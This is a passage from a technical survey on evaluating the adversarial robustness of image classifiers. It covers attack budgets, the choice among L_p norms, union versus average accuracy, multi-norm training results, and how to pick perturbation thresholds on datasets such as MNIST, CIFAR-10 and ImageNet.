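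The maintainers added this flag after testing a model by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. This follow-up took little work because it covered only one budget. With a fixed-budget attack, correcting the whole curve would have required repeating the work at every budget.

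The first test also takes less computation. In L-infinity, AutoAttack averaged at most 6,691 queries per image on any of Scionis and colleagues' 13 test models, little more than half the queries their largest ensemble uses for a whole curve.

These advantages justify using a common budget, but the resulting order isn't a general ranking of robustness. A leaderboard at 8/255 shows which model is most accurate at that budget, and a different model may be most accurate at 4/255. Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting the whole curve. An evaluation can include both comparisons by marking the claimed budget on the plot.

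### When a cheap estimate can reject a model

A weak attack can be enough to reject a classifier because every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a user requires 50% accuracy at 8/255 and a quick attack leaves 45%, the classifier fails. If the quick attack leaves 55%, the user has to keep testing, because an attack with more computation might lower accuracy below 50%.

The same logic applies to a comparison with an established model, provided both tests use the same images and norm. Scionis and colleagues rejected the candidate C9 after 4,000 queries per image by comparing it with the established model C6. At 8/255, C9 had 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries and C6 had 66.7% after 12,000. C9's curve was below C6's over the whole range, so C6 scored better on every measure that respects dominance. After all 12,000 queries, C9's accuracy at 8/255 was still 36.0%.

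When the curves cross, a test that takes little compute can still rule out the candidate for a particular use. If its accuracy is already lower around 8/255, the user can reject it for perturbations of that size, even if it is more accurate at 20/255. Similarly, a smaller area under its curve after 4,000 queries is enough to rank it lower by area, but doesn't show that it is worse at every perturbation size.

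A good result in a test that uses little compute deserves much less trust. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compared PGD attacks of 10 and 200 steps on 42 encoders (networks that turn inputs into features for other tasks). The 200-step attack lowered the robust accuracy of 17 of them by at least 20 percentage points. Accuracy under the 10-step attack was almost useless for predicting which encoders would drop, with a rank correlation of −0.006.

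A score based on the margins left by a one-step attack and the short attack was much more informative, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The 11 encoders with the highest scores were all among the 17, whereas 11 chosen at random would have included four or five of them. The other six of the 17 had lower scores, so a low score did not make the longer attack unnecessary either.

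## Choosing the norm

Which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the norm as well as the perturbation budget. Each norm permits a different set of changes to the input, and a classifier that withstands one set may fail on another.

### What resistance in one norm guarantees in another

For any perturbation δ of d coordinates,

‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖_∞

A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstands an L-infinity budget of 8/255 may not withstand AutoAttack's usual budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. This is true even though the L-infinity budget allows an L2 size of up to 1.74 and an L1 size of up to 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.4, which are 3.5 and 8 times the usual budgets. A perturbation within 8/255 reaches those sizes only by moving every coordinate a little, whereas an L1 attacker can concentrate a budget of 12 on twelve coordinates, moving each by about 32 times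 the L-infinity budget.

Resistance in one norm guarantees resistance in another only up to the size at which every perturbation in the second norm also fits within the first budget. For CIFAR-10, those sizes are:

| Budget withstood | Guaranteed in L-infinity | Guaranteed in L2 | Guaranteed in L1 | Guaranteed in L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in L-infinity | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 0.5 in L2 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
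| 12 in L1 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 | 12 |

The L-infinity guarantee covers perturbations up to only a sixteenth of the usual L2 budget and less than a 300th of the usual L1 budget. A guarantee within the L1 budget also covers L0 perturbations, because each coordinate can change by at most 1, so changing twelve coordinates gives an L1 perturbation of at most 12. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) chose to defend against L1 instead of L0 for this reason in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Robustness in L0 guarantees nothing in the other norms, because even a tiny budget in those norms lets an attacker change every coordinate slightly.

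Resistance in two norms together can guarantee more in a third. For a linear classifier with weights w and no limits on the coordinates, Σw_i² is at most max|w_i| · Σ|w_i|. Applying the distance formula for linear classifiers to all three norms gives

d₂ ≥ √(d₁ · d_∞)

If a linear classifier withstands perturbations of size 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L-infinity, it also withstands perturbations of size √(12 × 0.0314) = 0.61 in L2. This is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but the guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

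### Measured transfer between norms

Actual transfer can be much better than these guarantees, but it is uneven. Scionis and colleagues tested every model in all four norms, whatever norm its developers had used in training. The table gives accuracies under their 12,000-query ensembles for five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models. The last column ranks each model by the area under its curve.

| Model | Training norm | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 | Rank in L0, L1, L2, L-infinity |
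|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 13, 14, 16, 1 |
| C11 | L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 5, 2, 1, 12 |
| C8 | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 3, 1, 3, 16 |
| C16 | L0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 1, 18, 18, 18 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 2, 3, 7, 15 |

C6 keeps most of its accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 but almost none at an L1 budget of 12. C8 is among the top three models in L0, L1 and L2, but 16th in L-infinity. C16 ranks first in L0 but loses all its accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

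These models also differ in architecture and training method, so the training norm may not explain all of the differences. C10 and C11 are a closer match, since both are ResNet-18 networks from the same paper. C10, trained for L-infinity, has 57.4% accuracy at 8/255, 65.3% at the L2 budget and 4.4% at the L1 budget. C11, trained for L2, is 13 points worse than C10 in L-infinity, 12 points better in L2 and 39 points better in L1.

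A linear classifier shows why robustness in L1 and L-infinity can conflict. An input's L-infinity distance to the decision boundary is inversely proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and its L1 distance is inversely proportional to the largest absolute weight. If Σw_i² stays fixed, concentrating the weight on a few coordinates lowers the sum but raises the maximum, which increases robustness in L-infinity and reduces it in L1.

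On ImageNet, three of the ten models (I4, I9 and I10) rank in the top four in every norm. All ten were trained for L-infinity, but some of that training produces much better results in other norms than the rest. At an L1 budget of 40, for example, I4 keeps 40.7% accuracy and I7 keeps 1.9%. Because all ten models share a training norm, these rankings don't show that the training norm is unimportant.

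### Six MNIST classifiers in three norms

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) plotted accuracy against perturbation size in L0, L2 and L-infinity for six classifiers. One was their own method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), which learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best explains the image. Two others round each pixel to black or white before classifying the image.

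| Classifier | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbor | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 77% | 39% | 82% |

An evaluator who tested only L-infinity would rank adversarial training first and dismiss ABS, although ABS leads in L2 and is a close second in L0. They would also miss that the adversarially trained network is less robust than an ordinary one in L0. The median number of pixels that must be changed to fool the network is four for the adversarially trained network and nine for the ordinary one.

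Rounding also looks like a strong defense in the L-infinity column, but it leaves the ordinary network slightly less accurate under L2 attacks than it was without rounding. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding removes nearly any change of 0.3. An L2 budget of 1.5 lets an attacker move nine pixels by 0.5 each, which is enough to make them round the other way.

Gradient attacks had underestimated the adversarially trained network's weakness to L2 perturbations. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network kept 88% accuracy under the basic iterative method but only 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only predicted labels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced this to the network's first layer, where some filters output zero until a pixel exceeds 0.3. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push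 a black pixel past that threshold. An L2 attacker can, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gives a gradient attack no information about which pixels to change. Evaluators who extend a sweep to a norm that a model was not trained for should therefore include gradient-free attacks.

The ABS results are less certain than the others. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the model's structure prevents direct gradient computation and may give it an unfair advantage, although they designed an attack specifically for it.

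### Average and worst-case accuracy

Evaluators can combine accuracies from several norms by reporting either average accuracy, which is their mean, or worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy, usually called union accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within any of the budgets. Evaluators have to compute union accuracy image by image, as they do when combining attacks, because a classifier may fail on different images in each norm.

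Model C6 averages 45.7% over L1, L2 and L-infinity at the usual budgets, but its union accuracy is at most 7.8%, which is its L1 accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh say the average shows the trade-off between norms most clearly, but the worst case is the more natural measure for security because an attacker can pick the norm that works best on each image. *Auto-ART* measured both on ten RobustBench models and found that the average over norms was 12.3 points below L-infinity accuracy and the worst case 23.5 points below.

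Some papers use these terms differently. *Generalist++* (2025), which proposes a training method for several norms, reports "union robustness" but defines it as the average of L2 and L-infinity accuracy. This average can't be compared with union accuracy from other papers.

### A provable trade-off

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some data, no classifier can do well in both L1 and L-infinity. Their data has two equally frequent classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 coordinates:

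- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 1/2, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are independent and normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

The coordinate x₀ is a strong clue to the class. Each of the others is a very weak clue, but their sum can be reliable. Suppose p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. For class +1, the sum of the weak clues has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time.

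The theorem covers an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.04, and an L1 budget of 2.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

The L1 attacker can reverse x₀ but can change the sum by only 2, while the L-infinity attacker can shift the sum by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400 but can barely change x₀.

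The theorem states that no classifier, linear or not, can average more than 50%, the score of a classifier that always gives the same answer. The proof uses one simple attack in each norm:

1. In L-infinity, the attacker subtracts 2yη from each weak clue. The weak clues then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and x₀ stays the same.
2. In L1, the attacker replaces x₀ with −x₀, which costs 2. The strong clue then looks like that of the opposite class, and the weak clues stay the same.
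3. An example of class +1 after the L-infinity attack has a strong clue typical of +1 and weak clues typical of −1. So does an example of class −1 after the L1 attack.
4. No classifier can tell these two cases apart, so anything it gains against one attack it loses against the other. The two accuracies add up to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower that total.

The result depends on budgets large enough to reverse each kind of clue completely. With an L1 budget below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of x₀, and the first classifier would keep 95% accuracy in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't prove that image classifiers have the same limit.

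One experiment on CIFAR-10 tested for a trade-off between robustness to L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 and L1 perturbations of up to 2,000/255 (about 7.8). Networks trained for a single norm reached 71.0% accuracy against L-infinity perturbations and 66.2% against L1. Without a trade-off, one network could match both figures, and its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under both kinds of perturbation, could be as high as 66.2%. The best network trained on both norms reached 61.1%. It had 100% accuracy on its training images, so the problem was generalizing to new ones. The gap is consistent with a trade-off, but better training might narrow it.

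### Training on several norms at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with two strategies. The "average" strategy uses adversarial examples from every norm, and the "max" strategy uses only the example with the highest loss for each image. Maini and colleagues developed a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which combines the norms inside the attack. At each step, MSD computes one move for each norm, projects each result into that norm's permitted region, and continues from the point with the highest loss.

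They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
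| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training for L-infinity alone, MSD gives 2.7 points lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 2.2 points lower clean accuracy. Compared with training for L2 alone, it gives 2.7 points higher accuracy under L2 attacks but 9.1 points lower clean accuracy. The network trained only for L1 resisted PGD fairly well but failed against gradient-free attacks, so it is not a useful reference for judging MSD's accuracy under L1 attacks.

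On MNIST, MSD lost much more accuracy in L-infinity. At a perturbation size of 0.3, its accuracy was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for L-infinity training. It lost only 1.3 points in L2 and 5 points in L1 relative to networks trained for those norms. Its union accuracy was 58.4%.

Stronger attacks have since lowered some of these figures. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) report AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the standard budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. MSD's union accuracy in these results is 43.9%. E-AT picks either an L1 or an L-infinity attack at random during training. RAMP, their method, trains on the worse of the two attacks and also pushes the network to give similar scores under both. Each average below is the mean of the three accuracies.

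| Training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 53.4% | 43.9% |
| Max | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 53.4% | 44.6% |

The two methods with the highest averages have the lowest union accuracies. Good results in L2 raise the average, but an image that fails in L-infinity still counts as a failure in union accuracy. In every row, union accuracy is within 2 points of L-infinity accuracy, so most images that withstand the L-infinity attack also withstand the other two.

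The norm that limits union accuracy depends on the budgets. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 budget to 1.5, E-AT, which doesn't train on L2 attacks, had 41.0% accuracy in L-infinity and 52.9% in L1, but only 25.5% in both L2 and the union. RAMP, trained on L2 and L-infinity for this test, reached 37.1% union accuracy. The bound for linear classifiers suggests why L2 is the limiting norm here, since resistance to the L1 and L-infinity budgets guarantees resistance to L2 perturbations only up to size 0.61.

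With larger networks and extra training data, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, its best result was 29.1%, at budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights to RAMP and reports the best union accuracy so far at two combinations of budgets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable mix of specialized subnetworks. It reports 18.2% on CIFAR-100, against 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reports 39.7%, against 35.8%.

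### The dispute over realism

One criticism of L_p norms is that they don't match human perception. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that slightly rotating or shifting an image can cause a large L_p change that people barely notice. An extreme case is an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every coordinate by 1, which produces the largest possible distance in all four norms, but a person sees the same pattern. Conversely, a small L_p change can alter what people see if it removes an important edge.

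*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Of these, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Based on experiments with human observers, the paper also cautioned against several alternatives, including structural similarity (a common measure of image quality) and distances between a neural network's internal representations.

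Another criticism is that real attackers have no reason to stay within an L_p budget. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that required the usual small-perturbation rules. It recommends that researchers either adopt a more realistic threat model or justify small perturbations on grounds other than security. Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose between L-infinity noise and a small rotation and shift. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix the two, using part of each budget.

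Defenders of L_p norms accept much of this. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, calls norm-limited attacks a "toy game" that is not a current, applied security problem. It compares them to the fruit fly in biology, which researchers study because it is convenient. It argues that the norm should be seen mainly as a way to solve a labeling problem, rather than as a measure of perception. Nobody has labeled the perturbed images, but if the budget is small enough, the evaluator can assume that each one keeps the label of the original.

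The objection about perception is only partly right, because the labeling argument requires that images within the budget share a class, not that all similar-looking images lie within it. Rotated images that fall outside the budget therefore show that an L_p test is incomplete, but they don't make its results wrong. A small change that removes an important edge is a more serious problem, because the original label may no longer be correct.

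The other main defense is that L_p claims are testable. Carlini and colleagues argue that precisely limiting the attacker makes measures of robustness computable in principle. Failures under L_p attacks are also informative because they probably carry over to more realistic attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper about attacks on large language models, supports the case for precise definitions by arguing that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and that the newer problems are less clearly defined and even harder to evaluate.

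A more realistic distance can lose some of that precision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the L_p norm with LPIPS, which compares two images by a neural network's internal activations and agrees well with human judgments of similarity. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two images such a metric ranks as closer to a third. A robustness curve that used one would therefore measure perturbation size with a network that is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

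Jiang and Singh tested whether L_p training helps against attacks not seen in training, including simulated fog and snow, elastic distortion and JPEG-based changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained only for L-infinity classified 19.1% of images correctly under all the unseen attacks, and one trained with RAMP classified 26.1%. A network designed to handle natural image corruptions had 91.1% accuracy on them, compared with 75.5% for RAMP, but 0% under all the unseen attacks.

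## Choosing the perturbation threshold

After choosing a norm, an evaluator who wants to report accuracy at a single perturbation size must choose a threshold, the largest change that the classifier should withstand. A small threshold keeps the original label correct but leaves out larger changes that wouldn't mislead a person. A large one permits some changes that turn the image into something else, and the test then counts the classifier as wrong for labeling the new image correctly.

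*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is an L2 change of size 19, and the paper describes random noise of the same size as imperceptible. A threshold of 19 therefore requires a classifier to label the pineapple image "goldfinch", while any smaller threshold excludes the imperceptible noise.

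### Customary values

Risse and colleagues list the usual L-infinity thresholds as 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They say they know of nobody who has given reasons for these values. Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested at 0.3 and 8/255, wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they don't derive either number in the main text of their paper.

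Scionis and colleagues use a threshold of 4/255 for ImageNet, as do Jiang and Singh. Older work often used a smaller threshold. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.005, little more than one brightness level, as typical for a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The aim stated in *RobustBench*, keeping the true label the same, doesn't explain why the threshold should be 4/255 instead of 3/255 or 6/255.

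Researchers disagree about whether people can see a change of 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues call it imperceptible on CIFAR-10 but put the limit at 4/255 for the house numbers in SVHN. On ballot images, *Busting the Paper Ballot* found perturbations imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people rarely detected small perturbations but were much better at detecting those of 8/255.

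Some recent papers measure the distortion instead of assuming it is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses 8/255 for its main results and reports an average LPIPS distance of 0.067. For comparison, cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it gives 0.074, and saving it as a nearly lossless JPEG gives 0.006.

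Another precaution is to repeat an experiment at a second threshold. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 throughout and then tried 8/255, which made the robust models slightly less accurate but didn't change the conclusions.

A person can notice noise on a picture of a ship and still see a ship, so a visible perturbation doesn't necessarily change the correct label. We therefore can't use measurements of visibility to determine how large the threshold can be before the original label becomes wrong.

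### Distances between classes

Risse and colleagues approach that question by measuring the inter-class distance, the distance from an example to the nearest example of a different class. They used subsets of several data sets, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. The table gives L-infinity distances on the [0,1] scale.

| Data set | Smallest distance | Half the smallest | Largest distance |
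|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.70 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.71 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.62 |

Turning an MNIST digit into one from a different class requires changing at least one pixel almost all the way between black and white. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 per pixel can't do that, so the distance between classes doesn't rule out full robustness at that budget. But the two closest traffic signs from different classes differ by at most 0.07 in any pixel. The same attacker can turn either sign into the other, so no classifier can be robust on both signs at that budget.

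If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, no classifier can be fully robust to perturbations of size D/2 or more. The image halfway between them, whose coordinates are the averages of theirs, is D/2 from each, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. For the traffic signs, full robustness is therefore impossible from a perturbation size of 0.035, or about 9/255. Risse and colleagues put the limit for CIFAR-10 at about 0.25, the size at which an attacker can turn one image into another, but the halfway image lowers it to 0.135, or about 34/255.

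Every traffic sign in the data has a neighbor of another class within 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.31 every sign conflicts with at least one other. A classifier could still be right on some signs, but only by failing on their neighbors.

Conversely, Yang and colleagues prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier labels all of them correctly under every perturbation smaller than r. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. An input less than r from a cat image is more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier labels it "cat".

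Yang and colleagues measured the full training sets, which have more images and therefore smaller minimum distances between images with different labels. These distances were 0.737 on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. Half of each is 0.369 and 0.106 (27/255), still above the customary thresholds of 0.3 and 8/255. A single bad example can determine the minimum distance. SVHN contains a duplicate image with conflicting labels, which makes its minimum zero. After Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training examples, the minimum was 0.094.

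These results don't provide a way to train such a classifier. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from training with perturbations less than a fifth as large as class separation had suggested. Simple classifiers can also face tighter limits. Fawzi and colleagues proved that an accurate linear classifier can't be robust, however it is trained, if the means of the two classes are close together.

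Inter-class distance can also make a threshold look safer than it is, because it compares only images in the data set and an attacker can create new ones. MNIST digits are centered and straightened, and nearly every pixel is black or white, so even similar digits of different classes have a large L-infinity distance. But with a budget of 0.4, an attacker can draw a gray stroke on the black background or fade a white stroke to 0.6. The result may look like a different digit even if it doesn't resemble any image in MNIST.

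### When the correct answer changes within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues studied such images, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples. The perturbation changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

A program made some of the altered digits automatically. For each MNIST digit, it tried small rotations and shifts of digits from other classes, found the closest match, and used that as a guide for altering the original within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original label.

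| Permitted change | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in L-infinity | program | 21% |
| 0.3 in L-infinity | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 in L-infinity | program | 37% |
| 0.4 in L-infinity | hand | 88% |
| L0 (median of 25 pixels in successful attacks) | program | 55% |

None of the unaltered digits met this criterion, and all the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100. Robust accuracy uses the original labels, so a classifier that always gave the human answer would be marked wrong on at least 44 of the 50 digits altered by hand at 0.4.

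The opposite happened to an MNIST network proven to be at least 87% accurate at perturbations up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the program, its labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers many altered images whose original label is no longer right.

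Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the successful examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues agreed 0% of the time. These percentages come from few images, but the pattern also appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Larger training budgets led to more errors on invariance-based examples, and even networks trained below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

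Such networks can still score well on ordinary MNIST digits because the data set contains clues that are robust but irrelevant. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, although people don't recognize an 8 by counting bright pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no threshold avoids both kinds of error. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. If the norm doesn't match human judgment, some images farther than ε* from x still belong to its class, and a classifier that is robust only up to ε* may misclassify them. A classifier that is robust beyond ε* must misclassify the nearest image of the other class. A distance that always matched human judgment would solve the problem, but constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could use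 it to label any image correctly by finding the nearest labeled neighbor.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The usual CIFAR-10 threshold has a milder form of this problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 attacked images the network misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence.

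By this standard, 727 of the images, or about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%.

Two estimates by Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that 100% accuracy is the wrong target at 8/255. They estimate that people would average about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming that people would correctly label every image the network got right. They also fitted formulas to the results of many training runs, which predicted that even unlimited computation and data would raise the accuracy of networks only to about 90%.

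The exact share of invalid images is uncertain. The labelers were a few members of the research team, and they mislabeled some images even before the attack, though they did about 25% worse on the attacked versions. The attack targeted the network, not people, so other perturbations within 8/255 might change more human labels. Still, the study found changed labels at less than a third of 27/255, the limit implied by the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images.

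### Training at large budgets

Some researchers have nevertheless tried to make networks robust to larger perturbations, where ordinary adversarial training often fails. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that on MNIST the training loss barely fell when the perturbation budget was above about 0.35. They solved this by training at a smaller budget first, then for five passes through the data at the larger one. An MNIST network trained at 0.3 and then 0.4 kept 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

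| Training budget | Clean accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

Training at 32/255 reduced clean accuracy by more than half. Newer methods also lose accuracy. In *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 87.9% to 67.7% as the perturbation budget used in training rises from 4/255 to 16/255.

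Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels for part of this loss. At 16/255, an attacked picture of a frog can look partly like a deer, yet ordinary adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". Their method starts with ordinary adversarial training at smaller budgets. Once the budget passes 12/255, it alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

- To make images that should keep their label, the attack raises the loss while also keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. The network learns to give the same answer as before.
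- To make images that may have changed class, the attack uses a large budget against the network itself, because attacks on robust networks tend to produce features of another class. The network learns to give an answer partway between its predictions for the original and for a strongly perturbed version.

On a large CIFAR-10 network, the method reached 58.0% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method tested. Clean accuracy was almost the same. At 16/255, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 30.9%, under two gradient-free attacks, which tend not to change the label a human would give.

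It is less clear how much of the gain comes from separating the two kinds of image. In a smaller network, removing both the LPIPS term and the mixed predictions lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 0.9 points, but slightly raised accuracy at 16/255. The method also uses LPIPS and the network's own predictions, rather than human judgments, to decide which images keep their label.

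Addepalli and colleagues also found that low-contrast images change class under smaller perturbations than high-contrast ones. A single threshold can therefore be too large for one image and too small for another in the same data set.

### Networks fitted to one threshold

A network trained at one budget may resist perturbations up to that size but very few larger ones. Risse and colleagues found that the curve for a network trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.1 bends near 0.1, as does the curve for a network trained the same way on Fashion-MNIST. They consider this a possible sign of overfitting to the threshold. They report no such bend for similar networks trained at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on traffic signs.

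The drop can be much steeper. Shaeiri and colleagues tested an MNIST network adversarially trained at 0.3 and found 91% accuracy at 0.3 but 15% at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same sharp fall just past 0.3 in their own network. The filters that ignore pixel values below 0.3 may explain this, because they let part of a larger change through. Schott and colleagues concluded that this defense does little better than rounding every pixel to black or white.

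The accuracy at 0.3 is still valid despite such a drop, because the network was trained only on perturbations up to that size. But people see almost no difference between perturbations of 0.30 and 0.32, so a network whose accuracy drops between them is not judging images as people do. Testing slightly above the training budget is a simple way to check for this.

### Narrow and broad threat models

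A single experiment can refute a claim of robustness under a narrow threat model, such as all L-infinity perturbations up to 8/255. A broader claim, such as robustness to any change that wouldn't mislead a person, is closer to what users need, but testing it requires human judgments, and people don't always agree on what an altered image shows.

The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the test. If an attacker wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter that nobody watches, the changes can be obvious, so a small threshold leaves out most of the danger. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* considers systems with human operators, who could spot a visible attack, and concludes that small perturbations are the greater risk in such systems. A researcher comparing models with people needs a threshold at which people still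 give the original label.

Carlini and colleagues ask designers to justify whatever L_p bound they choose. If a defense is meant to be general, they also recommend testing it on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of random noise. A designer can make a precise claim at one bound and report the broader tests separately.

An attack that exceeds the stated budget is outside the threat model, so it doesn't refute the robustness claim, although it can show that the defense has limited practical use. An attack at a smaller budget can refute the claim. If designers claim 60% accuracy at 8/255, an attack at 6/255 that reduces accuracy to 50% proves them wrong, because the perturbed images also lie within 8/255 of the originals.

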